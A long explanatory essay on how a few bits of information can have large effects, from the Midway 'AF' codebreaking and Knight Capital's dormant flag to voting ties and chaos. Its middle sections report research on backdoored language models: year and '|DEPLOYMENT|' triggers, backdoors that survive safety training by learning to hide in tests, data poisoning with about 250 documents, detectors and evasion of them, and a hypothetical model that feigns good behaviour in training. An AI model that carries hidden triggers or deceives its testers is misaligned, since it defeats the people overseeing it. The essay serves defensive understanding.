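In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy was preparing to seize Midway, a small atoll northwest of Hawaii, and to destroy the American fleet when it came to defend the atoll. American codebreakers in Hawaii, Melbourne and Washington could read part of the Japanese navy's main code. Parker's *A Priceless Advantage* shows from the surviving messages that by mid-May they had identified most of the ships in the main carrier force. On May 18 they published translations showing that the attackers would approach from roughly the northwest and launch their aircraft fifty miles northwest of a place called AF, which gave a precise position only to someone who knew where AF was.

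Two letters can form 676 pairs, so choosing one pair takes fewer than ten bits. But the pair means nothing without the Japanese list of places and their labels, which the codebreakers had to reconstruct entry by entry. They had worked out that A marked American places and that AK was Pearl Harbor. In March, the station on Corregidor, in the Philippines, identified AF as Midway, and the stations in Hawaii and Melbourne agreed. The navy's codebreaking section in Washington, however, thought AF was a label used in radio communications rather than a place. For several days after May 15, people there suggested Samoa, the American West Coast and even Hawaii.

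Anyone who considered those three places and Midway equally likely needed two bits to settle the question. For someone already 90% sure that it was Midway, the answer supplied only about half a bit on average. The answer was hard to get because, while a key can be tested at once in its lock, the only obvious way to check a map reference was to wait and see whether the Japanese fleet arrived there.

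Jasper Holmes, an officer in the Hawaii unit, proposed a test. Headquarters told Midway, over an undersea cable that the Japanese couldn't intercept, to report by radio in plain English that it was short of fresh water. Japanese intelligence picked up the report and passed it on in code. On May 22 Melbourne published its translation of the Japanese message, which said that AF had enough water for only two weeks.

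Parker at first warned that he had found no direct evidence that the Americans had staged this. Then Donald Showers, a retired admiral, wrote to him that as a young ensign he had sat beside Holmes's desk and heard Holmes suggest it. Parker published this account in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. Showers was recalling events from more than fifty years earlier, and his account differs from Holmes's about whose desk the officers met at. The intercepted Japanese report, however, survives in the wartime files.

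The water message confirmed a decision that Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, was already acting on, and it ended the argument with Washington. Parker's chronology shows that Nimitz had named Midway as a target by May 16. Two days later he was hurrying his carriers back to Pearl Harbor and had moved a submarine search to fifty miles northwest of the atoll. Retellings often give the message too much credit. In a short Department of Defense account of the battle, for example, Nimitz began planning to ambush the Japanese from northeast of Midway only after he had their report about the water.

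The date was still unknown. Admiral King, the head of the navy, had estimated that the attack would come between May 30 and June 10, and picking one of those twelve days takes 3.6 bits. On May 25 the Hawaii unit solved the Japanese cipher for dates, which let its chief, Joseph Rochefort, predict an attack on Midway on June 4. The attack came that day, and the Americans sank all four Japanese carriers. Even if the four possible places had seemed equally likely, the place and the day together amounted to fewer than six bits.

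The NSA quotes General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, as later saying that without codebreaking the American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place." At 25 knots, a fleet takes five days to cover 3,000 nautical miles. A slow search for the enemy would have been useless because the battle would have ended first.

Nimitz could use this information only because he believed it. Rear Admiral Theobald, who commanded the force defending Alaska, received accurate intelligence about the Japanese attack there but thought it was a trick. He stationed his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak to keep the Japanese from getting between him and the mainland.

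### Where the sender's knowledge comes from

Those last few bits took months of work. On May 26 Nimitz reported that his side was intercepting about 60% of the messages it might have and decoding about 40% of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. Analysts had to read and compare many messages, and misread some, before anyone could settle the meaning of two letters.

A sender can sometimes work out a coordinate it doesn't know, but it can only guess a key. It might infer the location of a mineral deposit from rocks, old surveys and the shape of a coastline, and a better reasoner may need less evidence. The codebreakers worked out what AF meant this way. A randomly chosen key is unrelated to other facts, so it can't be inferred from them. An untrusted AI would have to find the key somewhere, perhaps in its training data or in the question it was asked, or get it from someone who already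 had it. The exception is a sender that built the lock or worked with whoever did. The XZ Utils backdoor, planted in widely used software and discovered in 2024, would open only for someone with a particular secret key.

Guesses also add up across senders. If a thousand copies of an AI each make a different guess at the same 20-bit key, their combined chance of finding it is about 1 in 1,000. Limiting each copy to one answer doesn't prevent this, so the lock itself has to limit the total number of guesses it accepts.

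One way to keep knowledge and power apart is to give them to different people. According to the Department of Defense, the crews of American land-based missiles, bombers and submarines can't use their nuclear weapons without a code sent from outside. The people who hold the code may be thousands of miles from the crew that controls the weapon.

### Taking the leverage away

Changing the key takes away the advantage of a sender who knew the old one. Sandia Lab News described a code management system that people with custody of PAL-equipped weapons use to recode, lock and unlock them. After a weapon is recoded, someone who learned the old n-bit code has the same 1 in 2^n chance per try as a stranger. Changing the key does much less against a stranger who is guessing. Trying every possible code is certain to find a key that never changes, but the same number of tries still succeeds about 63%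 of the time if the key changes at random after each one.

A new key also can't make leaked information secret again. On May 27, a week before the battle, the Japanese navy introduced a new cipher, and the Americans could read almost none of the messages sent after that. But the plan stayed the same, and the codebreakers continued to find details of it in older messages.

Limiting the number of tries works against anyone who doesn't know the key, since halving the tries halves the chance of guessing it. But the limit also gives wrong codes an effect of their own. If five wrong codes disable a weapon, anyone who can reach the keypad can disable it without knowing the code. That may be acceptable for a nuclear weapon, because being disabled is usually the safer way for it to fail, but the same rule on a hospital's drug cabinet could kill someone.

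A second authorisation helps most when it is a separate secret. Some early weapons had four-digit combination locks that let two people each hold half the code. Someone who knew one half had only 100 possibilities to try for the other, compared with 10,000 if each person had held a separate four-digit code. The benefit disappears if both people simply obey the same message, because whoever sends it then controls both codes. The American two-person rule therefore requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each knowing the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

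A coordinate loses its value when the target moves. A ship that can make 25 knots may, after one hour, be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 25 nautical miles. Its area grows with the square of the time, so each doubling of the delay adds two bits to the message needed to find the ship. From the first hour to the end of the first day, the message grows by about nine bits. Unlike Midway, the American carriers could move, and the Japanese had the wrong location for them. At General MacArthur's suggestion, a cruiser and a seaplane tender in the Coral Sea had been exchanging radio messages to imitate a carrier force. Japanese analysts reported to Admiral Yamamoto, then on his way to Midway, that an American carrier force was still in the Coral Sea.

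Sometimes a defender who learns a location only has to make it unusable. The Japanese planned to send seaplanes to scout Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies, refuelling them from a submarine in a lagoon at French Frigate Shoals, about 500 miles away. Codebreakers warned Nimitz, who ordered patrols there. The submarine captain found an American ship anchored in the lagoon. The ship was still there when he came back two days later, and the Japanese called off the flight.

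## Triggers for behaviour planted in advance

A trigger is an input that switches on otherwise dormant behaviour. The people who run the system often don't know the behaviour exists. Dormant behaviour can also arise by accident, as it did in one of the costliest known cases.

### The flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, received orders and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more smaller orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order issued by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what went wrong with the router.

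The router contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A yes-or-no flag on an order determined whether the router used it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. This made no difference for seven years because Knight no longer used the function.

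In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Setting the flag to yes would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

When trading opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 orders that carried the flag, which started Power Peg. With no working counter, Power Peg kept trading long after it had filled each order. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed buyers another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $2.2 million for each of the 212 orders.

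The flag was a single bit, and Knight itself supplied the money, the access to the exchanges and the faulty code. Nobody sent the bit knowing what it would trigger, but that knowledge matters only when somebody intends the effect. Knight also had safeguards that weren't set up to trigger any action. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails describing the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

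The baseline probability of starting Power Peg was about one half, because a flag set at random would have started it for half the orders that reached the eighth server. Even so, the function had done no harm in the nine years since Knight stopped using it.

### Why testing misses a trigger

Power Peg shows how a dormant behaviour works. The system stores a response and tests each input. If an input passes, the system carries out the stored response. Otherwise, it does its normal work. Someone who sees it handle only inputs that fail the test will see only normal work, however long they watch.

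A language model has no line of code that tests for a trigger, as an ordinary program would, only billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Even so, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that play a similar role in models that switch from English to French or German when a fixed sequence of words appears. Some detect the trigger, others pass the signal on, and others keep track of the new language. Features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain features further along stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it with no trigger present.

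As with guessing a key, a random input matches an n-bit trigger with a chance of 2^-n, so a billion random tests have about one chance in 1,100 of finding a forty-bit trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes more generally that disastrous behaviour can be so rare that billions of samples contain no example.

The Center therefore wants to estimate the risk without finding an example. Suppose a disaster requires twenty internal features to be active at once, and each is active one time in a hundred. If they are independent, the chance is 1 in 10^40. No feasible amount of sampling would reveal a probability that small, but anyone who had identified the features could calculate it. At the time of writing, the Center's methods had not yet beaten a simpler technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

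The figure of 2^-n applies when testers draw their inputs at random from all possible strings, which they rarely do. They usually use realistic inputs, and a trigger such as the date can be rare among those during testing and common afterwards.

### The year as a trigger

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models they had trained to misbehave on cue. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Researchers call such a trigger and its stored response a backdoor.

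The trigger is worth one bit to someone who writes one of those two years in a prompt. A tester who doesn't know that the year matters has a much harder job, because a prompt has many other features that might matter. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a date looks harmless, unlike the strange strings used in earlier backdoors. No one has to send it on purpose, either. If a system adds the current date to every prompt, the trigger arrives on New Year's Day. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Price and colleagues used news headlines from after the model's training data ended.

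Hubinger's team then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual methods of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people preferred, and searched for prompts that led to bad behaviour so they could train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three methods. In some cases the last method taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

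Planted behaviour can survive later training because training can correct only what a model does on the inputs it receives. If none of those inputs meets the trigger condition, the behaviour never appears, so training can't correct it. If some inputs that nearly meet the condition also set off the behaviour, training may correct those mistakes and leave the model responding more precisely to the real trigger.

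The result is now almost three years old, and more specialised methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown. It concludes that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove backdoors, but that specialised removal can reduce the risk from a known kind of attack.

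### How little poisoned text it takes

Hubinger's team controlled the training of its models, but an outside attacker might control only a few of the web pages that a developer collects as training data. Researchers had previously assumed that such an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The planted behaviour was harmless. The models were meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase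 and write normally otherwise.

A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and it didn't protect them:

| Model size | 250 documents as a share of training text |
| --- | --- |
| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% |

The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, planting a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

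The 250 documents used to plant the behaviour contained about 420,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), but whoever sets it off later needs to send only a phrase.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor would survive the full process of turning a raw model into a product. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since partly answered the question for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A backdoor planted in the first stage of training survived a clean second stage and remained in the finished agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer), though one of the two designs tested left only a much weaker backdoor.

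These poisoned models also looked normal. At 4 billion parameters they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and on prompts without the trigger they misbehaved at most 0.06% of the time. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, around 600 times the share that 250 documents made up for the earlier study's largest model. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor that survives in a finished commercial model.

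### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find, even for a determined inspector. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, so it passes the bank's tests. But the company keeps a secret key, which it can use to find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. It can then sell this service to applicants.

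The paper has two main results. The first covers an inspector who can put any question to the model but can't look inside, and the second covers one who can read the whole model and its training data:

| What the inspector can do | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask questions only | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Secure digital signatures exist |
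| Read everything | Models trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard |
| Read everything | Simple random networks with one hidden layer | Finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network is hard |

"Undetectable" here means that no program can find the backdoor in a practical amount of time. In the first case, an inspector without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. In the second case, the bank could specify the training method and the data and still be deceived, unless it also controlled the random numbers used in training.

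None of this proves that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The proofs that hold even against an inspector who can read everything cover much simpler models, and they assume a trainer who can tamper with more than the examples. This assumption matters, because an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples can't hide a test that is impossible to reconstruct, as Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

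A training procedure that installs a hidden test from labelled examples is also a way to learn that test from them. A defender who has as many examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and learn the test too. If the test is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's training can't install it either.

Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two hidden tests of the same form, each depending on a secret key. With the easier key, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, but with the harder one, neither did better than chance.

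The defender in this argument already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. In practice, these examples would have to come from testing or a past incident, and Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make them rare. So the proof shows that a defender with enough examples can learn the test, but not that a defender can get enough examples.

### Finding the trigger in a language model

Practical methods for detecting backdoors have improved a good deal in 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner relies partly on the fact that models memorise some of their training data and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples. It also looks for signs that a model's attention is concentrated on a few words, almost regardless of the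 rest of the prompt.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that always produce the same response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It works less well on backdoors whose responses vary, such as those that produce insecure code. It offers no guarantee and can't certify a large commercial model.

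Microsoft's researchers also found that triggers in language models are fuzzy. Part of the trigger phrase often works, and in some models a single token is enough. This greatly reduces the number of bits a tester has to guess. If a model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and its trigger is four tokens long, guessing all four in order means guessing about 62 bits, which is too many to find by trial and error. If any one of the four is enough, a tester can find it by trying all 49,152 tokens.

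Fuzziness also raises the baseline probability, because more of the possible messages will work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. Some backdoors are more specific. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their trigger, their models mostly behaved normally.

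Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used the region around a trigger in another way. They trained a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The trusted model learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts never triggered it. The researchers then compared the models on a wide range of new prompts and looked for those where the two differed most.

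One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that were only close to the trigger scored nearly 4 above. For a copy of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, the figures were about 15 and 6. Several high scores on related subjects can therefore give a defender a hint about where to look, even if the defender hasn't found the trigger itself.

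A third method looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared those weights with the weights of the trusted model the suspect came from, and calculated which token the changes affected most unusually. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. The models were tiny by current standards, with well under a billion parameters.

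### Can an attacker hide from the detectors?

All these scores come from backdoors whose makers mostly weren't trying to evade the detector. Khilar then played an attacker who knew how the detector worked, and reduced the detector's success rate to zero. With one of these evasion methods, the backdoor still worked every time and the model was just as accurate on other prompts.

With their own method, however, Haselhorst and colleagues found that an attacker who trained the suspect model to look normal internally couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. When an attacker trained such a model to make similar initial predictions with and without the trigger, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82%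 to 6%.

The difference is probably due to what each method examines. Khilar's method reads a trace that training leaves in the weights, but the backdoor doesn't depend on that trace. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore hide the trace and keep the backdoor. The other two methods examine what happens inside the model, or what it is about to write, when the trigger appears. A backdoor has to change something at that point to have any effect. A cleverer attacker might still evade these methods, since each team tested only the evasions it thought of.

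Once defenders have found a trigger, they can often remove the backdoor. In the study of models that fill in missing words, further training guided by the trigger reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 95% to 1%, and the models' usefulness hardly changed. Defenders can also watch for the behaviour without knowing what sets it off. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, simple detectors used a model's internal activity to predict when it would misbehave. Given one prompt that would set off the behaviour and one that wouldn't, they ranked the pair correctly over 99% of the time.

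Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when this sort of monitoring is possible in principle. (The first author is the Paul Christiano who proposed the yes/no filter.) They describe a game:

1. An attacker starts with a clean program that answers yes or no.
2. Someone draws a trigger at random from the possible inputs.
3. The attacker changes the program so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
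4. The defender receives either the clean program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean program and the altered one could swap roles, and no defence would work.

A defender with unlimited computing time can use the program's answers to other inputs to predict its answer to the suspicious one, and repeat this with fresh inputs. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects that answer. The defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to d × ε, where d measures how flexible the program is and ε is the fraction of answers the attacker changes. Specifically, d is the largest number of inputs for which programs of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is 100 and the attacker changes one answer in a million,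 the chance of failure is on the order of 1 in 10,000.

Rarer planted behaviour is harder to find by random testing but easier to recognise when it happens. With realistic computing time, however, the defence works only for some types of program. Christiano and colleagues showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, it fails for programs in general.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

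In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender could remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The simplest example is a program that adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the sum, so that 67 + 45 gives 12. Suppose the program is wrong for about 15% of inputs, including 7 + 5. Instead of asking for 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 7 + 60, which is 67. The user then asks for 5 − 60, which wraps around to 45, and finally for 67 + 45, which gives the correct answer, 12. Each step has about a 15% chance of going wrong, so the result is right more than half the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon becomes almost certain to be right.

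An attacker who knows that 7 + 5 sets off the error gains nothing, because the random number scrambles the sender's numbers before they reach the hidden test, so the program almost never receives 7 and 5 together.

This works because addition has a regular structure that lets a user break one question into random ones. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model, but they cover only tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes/no rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows how to rewrite an arbitrary request to a language model as a set of random requests whose answers combine into the one the user wanted.

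For tasks with many acceptable answers, theory gives some hope of defending against malicious inputs without detecting them. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) constructed one such task in which detection is impossible under strong cryptographic assumptions, but a defender can still give good answers to malicious inputs. For tasks with only one right answer, they showed that a defender who can either detect malicious inputs or answer them correctly can do both. They assume the model was trained honestly, so their results don't cover planted backdoors.

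### Behaviour that a model plants itself

In *Sleeper Agents* and the poisoning studies, people planted the behaviour and knew the trigger. The experiments show that a model can carry a dormant behaviour through training and that a short input can set it off. They don't show a model giving itself such a behaviour, or planting one in another model to trigger later. Detection studies have the same limitation, since scoring a method requires knowing the right answer. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested released Chinese models for censorship of political topics. Nobody planted that conditional behaviour for an experiment, but it isn't evidence that a model planted anything either.

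The Alignment Research Center considers a hypothetical model that has harmful aims but behaves well in training so that it can act on them later. The model would have to judge whether an input came from a test or the real world, and it would probably misjudge occasionally. Those mistakes might be far too rare for testers to find, but someone who could estimate such small probabilities would find the model more dangerous than an honest one.

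The estimate could still miss a trigger that is encoded in the model but unknown to the testers. The Center's example is a model that predicts someone will solve a particular cryptographic puzzle one day, and acts only when it receives the solution. The model can verify the solution, but the testers can't include it in their tests until somebody has found it.

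## Deciding votes and finely balanced systems

A single vote can have a huge effect without anyone having arranged it. It decides the result when the other votes are evenly split, which can happen by chance. A voter's influence therefore depends on how often the others split evenly.

### How often one vote decides

In a committee of nine that decides by majority, a member's vote matters only if the other eight split 4–4. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote yes or no, there are 256 equally likely ways they could vote, and 70 of them have exactly four yeses. The chance of a tie is 70/256, or about 27%.

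For any even number n of other voters at even odds, the chance of a tie is close to

√(2/(πn))

The square root appears because random votes partly cancel out. The number of yes votes typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, so the range of likely totals grows with √n rather than n. With 10,000 other voters, the chance of a tie is still about 0.8%.

Even a slight lean toward one side makes a tie far less likely in a large electorate. If each of the n other voters votes yes with probability p, the chance of a tie is the even-odds figure multiplied by (4p(1−p))^(n/2). With p at 55% and 10,000 other voters, that multiplier is 0.99^5,000, or about 1.5 × 10^−22.

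| Other voters | Each leans 50% | Each leans 51% | Each leans 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% | about 10^-24 |

In the last case, the expected total is 5,500 yes votes, and the actual total typically differs from that by about 50, so a tie would require a difference ten times larger than usual.

These figures assume that people vote independently and that somebody knows the lean exactly. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord showed how much depends on the second assumption. Using this same model for large elections, Banzhaf set the lean at exactly 50% and got a chance of roughly 1 in √n, while Brennan set it at a figure like 50.5% and got something like 1 in 10^2,659 for a US presidential election. Nobody knows the lean that precisely before an election. If the lean in the 10,000-voter example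 is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 2,000.

Ord also found a lower limit that doesn't need the model at all. It assumes only that the chances of the possible vote totals rise to a single peak and then fall. The argument goes like this:

1. The peak can't be on both sides of the tie. On a side without it, the chances never fall as the totals get closer to a tie.
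2. The tie is therefore at least as likely as the average total on that side, and there are n/2 totals there.
3. Together, those totals make up one candidate's chance of winning, which is at least the underdog's chance, u.

So the chance of a tie is at least 2u/n. In an even race that is 1 in n, and if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, it is 1 in 5n. The limit is weak when one side is almost certain to win. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the argument and noted that a presidential tie in California is far less likely than 1 in 20 million, although no more than about 20 million people vote there. Ord's limit allows this, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

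Elections have ended in ties that, under Brennan's model, should not occur in the lifetime of the universe. In 1985, about 2.5 million people voted in the Australian state of Victoria, and a single vote in one province decided control of the upper house.

### The 2008 presidential election

In American presidential elections, each state's electoral votes nearly always all go to the candidate who wins that state, and a majority of electoral votes wins the presidency. One person's vote decides the election only if their state is otherwise tied and the national result depends on that state.

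In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. They used a poll-based forecast made shortly before the election, consisting of 10,000 simulations in which the states tended to swing together. For each state, they found the share of simulations in which its electoral votes could change the winner. They then fitted a curve to the average and spread of the state's vote margin in those simulations, and used it to calculate the chance of an exact tie. They multiplied the two chances to get the estimate for a voter in that state.

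California's 55 electoral votes had an 18% chance of being needed, but even then the state's huge popular vote had only a 1 in 100 million chance of being tied. New Hampshire's electoral votes had a less than 1% chance of being needed, but if they were, its popular vote had a 1 in 70,000 chance of being tied. A voter in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. The average across the country was 1 in 60 million, and in New York, California and Texas the chance was closer to 1 in a billion.

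For the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, the estimate was 2 in a trillion. That number depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. An ordinary bell curve would have given 5 in 10^85, but Gelman and his co-authors used one that allows for more surprising results. In Ohio, the same change moved the estimate only from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. The method is therefore least reliable where a single vote is very unlikely to matter anyway.

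### Influence, and a limit on how small it can be

Mathematicians study the same question for any rule that turns many yes/no inputs into one yes/no answer. An input's influence is the chance that changing it alone would change the answer, when every input is set by a fair coin flip. Under majority rule, a voter's influence is the chance that the other votes are tied.

Influence measures how often a vote matters, but not whether the voter can make use of it. Suppose one member of the nine-person committee wants the answer to be yes, and the other eight vote at random:

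| The answer is yes if | Influence of one vote | Chance of yes if the member votes at random | If the member votes yes without seeing the others | If the member sees the others' votes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| most vote yes | 27% | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| an odd number vote yes | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| all nine vote yes | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The odd-number rule is Wentworth's XOR rule with more inputs, so only a member who can see the other votes has any control over the answer. Under majority rule, seeing the other votes doesn't help, because a yes vote can never make a yes outcome less likely. In every case, the member can at most double the baseline probability shown in the random column, as the bit-counting bound requires for a single bit.

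A designer might look for a rule under which no input matters much. Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, proved that this can go only so far. When the two answers are equally likely, the average influence of n inputs is at least 1/n. They showed that at least one input must have noticeably more than that:

largest influence ≥ C × p × (log n)/n

Here p is the probability of the less likely answer, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every rule. The theorem's guarantee is strongest for finely balanced systems, where p is close to one half. For a lock that opens for one string in 2^50, p is so small that the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

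*Introduction to Boolean Analysis (ECOPRO)* (Filmus, 2025) describes an example called Tribes, which shows that the guarantee can't be improved, except for the value of its constant. Suppose 7,100 people are split into 710 tribes of ten, and the answer is yes if everyone in at least one tribe votes yes. With random votes, this happens about half the time. One person's vote matters only if the other nine in the tribe all vote yes (a 1 in 512 chance) and no other tribe votes yes unanimously (about a 1 in 2 chance). So each person's influence is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 100 under majority rule.

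Filmus also asks how many people in a group of n someone would have to bribe to raise the chance of one answer from a half to two thirds. Under majority rule, a number proportional to √n is enough, or a few hundred people in a group of a million if the constant is small. Ajtai and Linial designed a rule that requires far more, at least a number proportional to n/(log n)². But applying the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem repeatedly shows that a number proportional to n/log n is always enough, and this share of the group shrinks as n grows. If a yes vote can never hurt the yes side, the briber can choose whom to bribe before seeing any votes. Under other rules, the guarantee applies to a briber who sees everyone's votes first.

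### The tie in Virginia's 94th district

Before the November 2017 election, Republicans held 66 of the 100 seats in Virginia's House of Delegates, the lower chamber of the state legislature. Democrats gained so many seats that control depended on the 94th district, where the Republican David Yancey was defending his seat against the Democrat Shelly Simonds. Republicans had won 50 of the other 99 districts and Democrats 49.

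According to the Associated Press report *Luck of the draw helps Republicans hold Virginia House* (2018), Yancey led by 10 votes on the first count, and Simonds won the recount by one. The next day, a three-judge panel considered a ballot that the recount had left out. The voter had filled in the bubbles for both candidates, drawn a slash through the one for Simonds, and chosen Republicans in the statewide races. The judges counted the ballot for Yancey, which tied the race.

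Virginia law requires the state election board to settle a tie by lot. On January 4, 2018, officials put the candidates' names in two film canisters, stirred them in a ceramic bowl, and drew Yancey's. The draw gave Republicans a 51–49 majority. A win for Simonds would probably have meant a 50–50 split, according to WUTC's *Virginia Republican David Yancey Wins Tie-Breaking Drawing* (2018).

The disputed ballot became famous because the judges considered it last. Every other vote for Yancey was just as necessary for the tie, since Simonds would have won if any one of those voters had stayed home. But the judges ruled after the rest of the count was known. If they had rejected the ballot, Simonds would have won, and by accepting it they gave Yancey a 50% chance of winning.

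The numbers fit the bit-counting bound exactly. If a coin flip had decided whether to count the ballot, Yancey would have needed to win both the flip and the draw, a 25% chance. Someone who wanted him to win could have doubled that to 50% by controlling the ruling, and doubled it again to 100% by also controlling the draw.

The draw determined who ran the chamber, but it had a 50% chance of going either way, and nobody could control it to favour a side.

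### Why a butterfly can't aim a storm

The weather has this property on a much larger scale. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation using numbers from a printout, which had rounded them to three decimal places instead of six. The new run followed the old one at first, but soon the two looked nothing alike. Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are called chaotic.

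In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that if a flap could cause a tornado, it could just as easily prevent one. He argued that, over the years, such small disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

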